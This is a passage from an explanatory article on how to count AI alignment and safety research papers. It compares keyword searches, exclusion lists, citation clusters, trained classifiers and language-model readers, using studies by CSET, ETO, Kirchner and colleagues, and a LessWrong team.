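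When target papers are rare, labeling a sample of the accepted papers is a better use of labels. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers are target papers and the classifier has the error rates measured for GPT-5.4. It will accept about 404 papers, of which 87 are target papers and 317 are not. A test set with 94 irrelevant papers only narrows the specificity to between 91% and 99%, so the Rogan-Gladen estimate could be negative or as high as 340. If two people instead label 200 of the 404 accepted papers and find 43 target papers, the interval for precision is about 16% to 28%. The first formula, hits × precision / recall, then gives between 76 and 128 target papers, not counting the uncertainty in recall. The two formulas would agree if every rate were exact. Precision is easier to estimate here because the labelers sample from the accepted papers, which include all the false positives.

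The Rogan-Gladen correction does have an advantage for comparisons over time, because sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when target papers become more common, while precision changes. One set of error rates might therefore serve for several years, but only if the features the classifier uses stay similar within each kind of paper. Scholtus and van Delden warn that the error rates may change if someone updates the classifier between two periods, or if the features it relies on become more or less common.

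Newer papers on word alignment, one of the older senses of "alignment", share more vocabulary with AI alignment research than earlier ones did, so a classifier tested on papers from 2018 could accept more of them by mistake. Its specificity would then fall, and if the correction still used the 2018 figure, the extra mistakes would look like growth in AI alignment research. Preventing this requires labeling a new test set for each period, with enough papers on the older senses to estimate how often the classifier wrongly accepts them.

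## Replacing the bare keyword with phrases, citation clusters or classifiers

Correcting a keyword count requires labeling a new sample for every year and venue, so a better way of selecting papers could save work. The main options are more specific phrases, groups of papers that cite one another, classifiers trained on examples, and language models that read every abstract.

Schoeberl and colleagues tested their keyword list against three alternatives, again for AI research in general.

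| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Recall on leading AI conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Automatic subject labels | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Citation clusters | 89% | 72% | 76% |
| Trained classifier | 89% | 87% | 81% |

The classifier had an advantage because it learned from arXiv's own subject categories and its training data included many of the conference papers. The leading repositories have no category for AI safety, so anyone counting alignment papers has to create the labels first.

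The four methods together selected about 5 million publications from the much larger merged collection, but only 595,000 appeared in all four selections. The share with a Chinese affiliation ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the method, so the choice of method can also affect comparisons between countries.

### Phrases and exclusion lists

Searching for the phrase "AI alignment" excludes most older senses but misses target papers that use other words. Another option is to search for "alignment" and use an exclusion list to drop hits that contain phrases like "word alignment" or "domain adaptation". The earlier invented query returned 2,000 hits, including 900 target papers, and missed another 300 target papers. If the list removed 700 of the 1,100 false positives and 45 of the target papers, precision would rise from 45% to 68%, while recall would fall only from 75% to 71%.

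That looks like a good trade, but most of the 45 lost papers are borderline ones, such as the translation study by Wu, Nagata and colleagues and Wu and Choudhury's work on reward models. Someone studying how alignment research draws on older techniques would lose the papers they most wanted.

Exclusion lists also go out of date. A list from 2023 probably wouldn't include "representation alignment", which became common in image generation after the REPA paper of 2024. The list wouldn't filter out papers on that technique, so they would look like growth in AI alignment research.

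A less strict version deletes the excluded phrase from the text and checks whether the search term still appears. This would keep the paper by Wu, Shi and colleagues on vision-language models, because its abstract uses "alignment" in both senses, but not the translation study, whose abstract uses only the older sense. The safest use of the list is to sort hits into two piles and read a sample from the pile marked for exclusion.

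### Citation clusters

A paper on matching French words to English ones mostly cites other translation papers, whatever its title. Citations can therefore separate the senses of "alignment" without relying on vocabulary.

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The map groups publications into clusters by their citations. They looked for clusters on robustness (whether systems hold up under attack or in new conditions), interpretability, and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal instead of being given a fixed one.

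1. They took search terms from three overviews of AI safety and the papers cited there, leaving out terms that were too broad. "Adversarial example" stayed, but "distributional shift" went, because researchers use it in many areas of machine learning.
2. They listed every cluster in which at least 5% of papers contained a search term and at least 50% were about AI. There were 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to be about a safety topic.
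4. They read titles and abstracts from a random sample of each remaining cluster and dropped those in which fewer than 40% of papers were relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

Only one of their 25 search terms, "AI alignment", contains the word "alignment". The low 5% threshold let them find papers that use other vocabulary, as long as a few neighboring papers used the expected terms. It also let in clusters on unrelated subjects, including spelling correction, probably because "error correction" was one of the robustness terms. They removed those clusters by reading the titles.

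| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |

Multiplying each cluster's size by its share of relevant papers gives a total of about 12,700 relevant papers. An appendix gives lower shares for two of the reward learning clusters, 56% instead of 81% and 59% instead of 62%, which would reduce the total to about 12,400. Either way, more than 80% of the papers were relevant to one of the three areas.

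None of the 13 shortlisted clusters was mainly about an older sense of "alignment", partly because the search terms would have brought in few such clusters.

Clusters were much less useful for deciding what belongs in the field. Reward learning is the closest of the three areas to AI alignment, but Toner and Acharya found it an awkward fit even for AI safety. Much of the work seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They included research on robots that imitate human demonstrations, which makes up most of the 2,252 papers in the largest reward learning cluster, but called the decision borderline.

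The rules also excluded a cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI because fewer than half of them counted as AI research. Many people would expect to see this cluster, which includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues. Toner and Acharya noticed it while exploring and described it in an appendix. They estimated that 41% of its papers were relevant, which would have just passed the test in step 4.

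A cluster count is difficult to continue over time because the clusters change as new papers add citations. CSET updated its map between the analysis and its publication, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. The brief lists the closest match for each, but a count using the new clusters would be a new series.

### Classifiers trained on examples

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) ran into a problem with their sources when they collected the field's literature for *Understanding AI alignment research*. In their collection, the number of alignment papers on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019, while the number of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, kept increasing.

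The decline was not real. One of the team explained in the comments on their post *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* that many of the reading lists they had used dated from 2020 or earlier, and nobody had updated them. The team had added newer papers by hand, but cautiously, to keep out irrelevant ones.

They trained a classifier to find the missing papers:

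1. They took the 707 arXiv papers in their collection as examples of alignment research.
2. They took 1,679 other arXiv papers that those papers cited as examples of research that wasn't about alignment.
3. They used an existing language model, SPECTER, to turn each title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers.
4. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest.

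Logistic regression gives each of the 768 numbers a weight. If *x* is a paper's vector, *w* the weights and *b* a constant, the paper's score is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*))).

The score falls between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a sum of 1 gives 0.73. Kirchner and colleagues accepted papers that scored above 0.75, so they would accept a paper with a sum of 2 but not one with a sum of 1. They chose this cutoff by looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored and skimming papers.

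On the test papers, the classifier had an AUC of 0.75. It would score a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team called this good performance, though the classifier misranks one pair in four. The test was hard because papers that alignment researchers cite tend to resemble alignment research. Some may even have been alignment papers that the team had cautiously left out, in which case high scores for them were wrongly counted as errors. The classifier easily rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

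The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category. The published dataset lists 4,621 filtered papers from that category, more than six times the original 707. With these included, the decline disappeared and the arXiv count rose as quickly as the number of forum posts.

The classifier probably corrected the direction of the trend, since the reading lists clearly lacked recent papers. The rate of growth is less certain, because if the classifier wrongly accepts a steady share of other AI papers, its false positives increase whenever the whole category grows. Kirchner and colleagues don't report what share of the 4,621 papers were really about alignment, so nobody can correct for this. It's also unclear how well the classifier handles the older senses of "alignment", because few of the negative examples in its training data are likely to have been about translation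 or image captions.

### A classifier with a written definition

ETO, the Georgetown data project, trained its classifier on labels from people applying a written definition of AI safety research. The definition covers work on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few harmful side effects. AI alignment is one of ten topics that normally qualify. The others include explainability, unwanted bias, testing, and robustness to noisy data or distribution shift.

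The definition normally excludes research agendas, so the Singapore Consensus wouldn't count. It also excludes most work on privacy and studies of safety research, such as the counts this method produces. Papers that mainly stress better benchmark scores are less likely to count.

According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labeled the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles. Other researchers independently labeled 256 of them, and agreement was 75%. If that figure is simple percent agreement, the labels differed on 64 articles, so even people with a detailed definition often classified articles differently.

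The developers then wrote 83 simple rules for guessing whether an article was about safety, used those guesses to label thousands more, and trained the classifier on the result. Against the human labels, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Precision is probably lower across all AI research, because staff picked many of the test articles from places where safety work was likely to appear.

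This classifier is still partly a keyword search, since 69 of its 83 rules match words, text patterns or dates. If a rule treats a recent publication year as a sign that an article is about safety, it may inflate the measured growth of safety research.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the latest release, which covers 2019 to 2024. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with American authors (21% of the total) and 6,772 with Chinese authors (12%). Either pair of figures implies a total of about 56,000 safety articles. The corresponding figures for all AI research imply about 1.84 million articles, so safety makes up roughly 3% of AI research, up from 2% in the previous release.

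The country figures need more caution than the total. In the previous release, for 2018 to 2023, ETO reported that 30% of about 45,000 articles had American authors, which is about 13,500. The new release replaces 2018 with 2024, a much busier year, yet its American count is about 1,700 lower. American researchers almost certainly didn't publish less. The most likely cause is that ETO revised its data on authors' affiliations between the two releases. The fall in the American share from 30% to 21% therefore probably reflects that revision rather than the United States falling behind.

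### Language models as readers

A language model can apply a written definition without thousands of training labels. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify 55,794 accepted papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It also scored how central safety was to each safety paper. The 2,328 safety papers made up 4.2% of the total, and their share rose steeply over the period.

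The LessWrong team notes that counting only accepted papers leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears, and that the boundary between safety and the neighboring classes is fuzzy. The team also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models were poor at this and that people's judgments could contradict one another.

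They refined their instructions to the model and published its reasoning for each paper, but they don't report testing it against human labels. The 2019 result is still a useful check on false positives. The model accepted only 9 of that year's 2,701 papers as safety research, so even if all 9 were mistakes, it wrongly accepted just 0.3%. At the same error rate, about 37 of the 999 papers it accepted in 2026 would be false positives. Most of the growth must be real, unless newer papers are far easier to mistake for safety research. This check doesn't measure how many safety papers the model missed.

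Reading every paper in a larger collection can take a lot of work, so some researchers, including Roytburg and Miller, first narrow the pool with keywords. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) started with main-track papers from four language processing conferences, kept those whose titles contained at least one of 30 terms, including "alignment", and had Anthropic's Sonnet 5 classify the remaining 2,169 papers. The study compared these with papers from a workshop. Although the researchers had human-checked labels for the workshop papers, they used Sonnet's labels for both groups so that the same kinds of error would affect each.

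The language model can remove the false positives that such a keyword list produces, but it can't recover the papers that the list misses. A target paper called "Teaching chatbots to follow human intent" wouldn't reach the model if none of its title words were on the list.

### How the bare word compares

Nobody seems to have published a count of the bare word "alignment" for the same three conferences. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) comes close by ranking the keywords that authors chose for their ICLR submissions. In 2025, "alignment" entered the top 20 and "contrastive learning", a common method for matching images with text, dropped out. This is weak evidence that AI alignment, rather than cross-modal alignment, caused the rise.

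PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) counts 503 papers in a wider category, "Alignment / RLHF / preference optimization". They make up 22.3% of that year's ICLR papers on large language models. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a form of preference tuning.

The blog counted 503 papers at one conference, more than the 457 on alignment training that the LessWrong team found at 23 conferences. The two numbers measure different things. In the blog's count, a paper can fall into several categories, and any work on preference tuning seems to qualify. The LessWrong team's model gave each paper only one topic, and only after classifying it as AI safety. A paper on tuning a model to write better summaries would fit the blog's category, but the LessWrong model would probably classify it as general capabilities. Some of the 503 may use "alignment" in an older sense,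 but the difference would be large even if none did.

Comparing a keyword search with the model's labels would be fairly easy because the LessWrong team has published its classifications. Someone could search the same papers for "alignment", count how many hits the model had labeled as safety research, and read a sample of the rest to estimate how many used the word in an older sense.

### Why better methods still give different totals

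Clusters, classifiers and language models all use more context than a single word, so they should confuse translation with AI safety much less often than a keyword search does. None of these projects reports how often that confusion remains. But the larger disagreements come from decisions about what to include:

| Topic | Toner and Acharya | ETO | LessWrong team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models | Include | Include | Include |
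| Explaining how models work | Include | Include | Split between two classes |
| Unfair bias | Leave out | Include | Put in a separate class |
| AI policy | Leave out | Mostly leaves out | Include |

For 2019 to 2024, the LessWrong team's data has 585 safety papers among 31,566, or 1.9%, compared with ETO's figure of about 3%. Part of the difference comes from using different collections of papers, but ETO also includes work on bias that the LessWrong team assigns to ethics and fairness, so both figures could be right under their own definitions.

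Even a better method can let an older sense of "alignment" back into the count. A strict count of AI alignment research excludes the lung cancer study by Vardi and colleagues. But ETO's definition covers distribution shift, where systems have to work on unfamiliar data, so its classifier could correctly accept the study under that definition.

Publishing a topic for every paper lets readers decide for themselves what counts as alignment. Someone who doesn't consider interpretability part of alignment can subtract 657 papers from the LessWrong total. Readers can't do this with ETO's single total for AI safety or with a keyword count.
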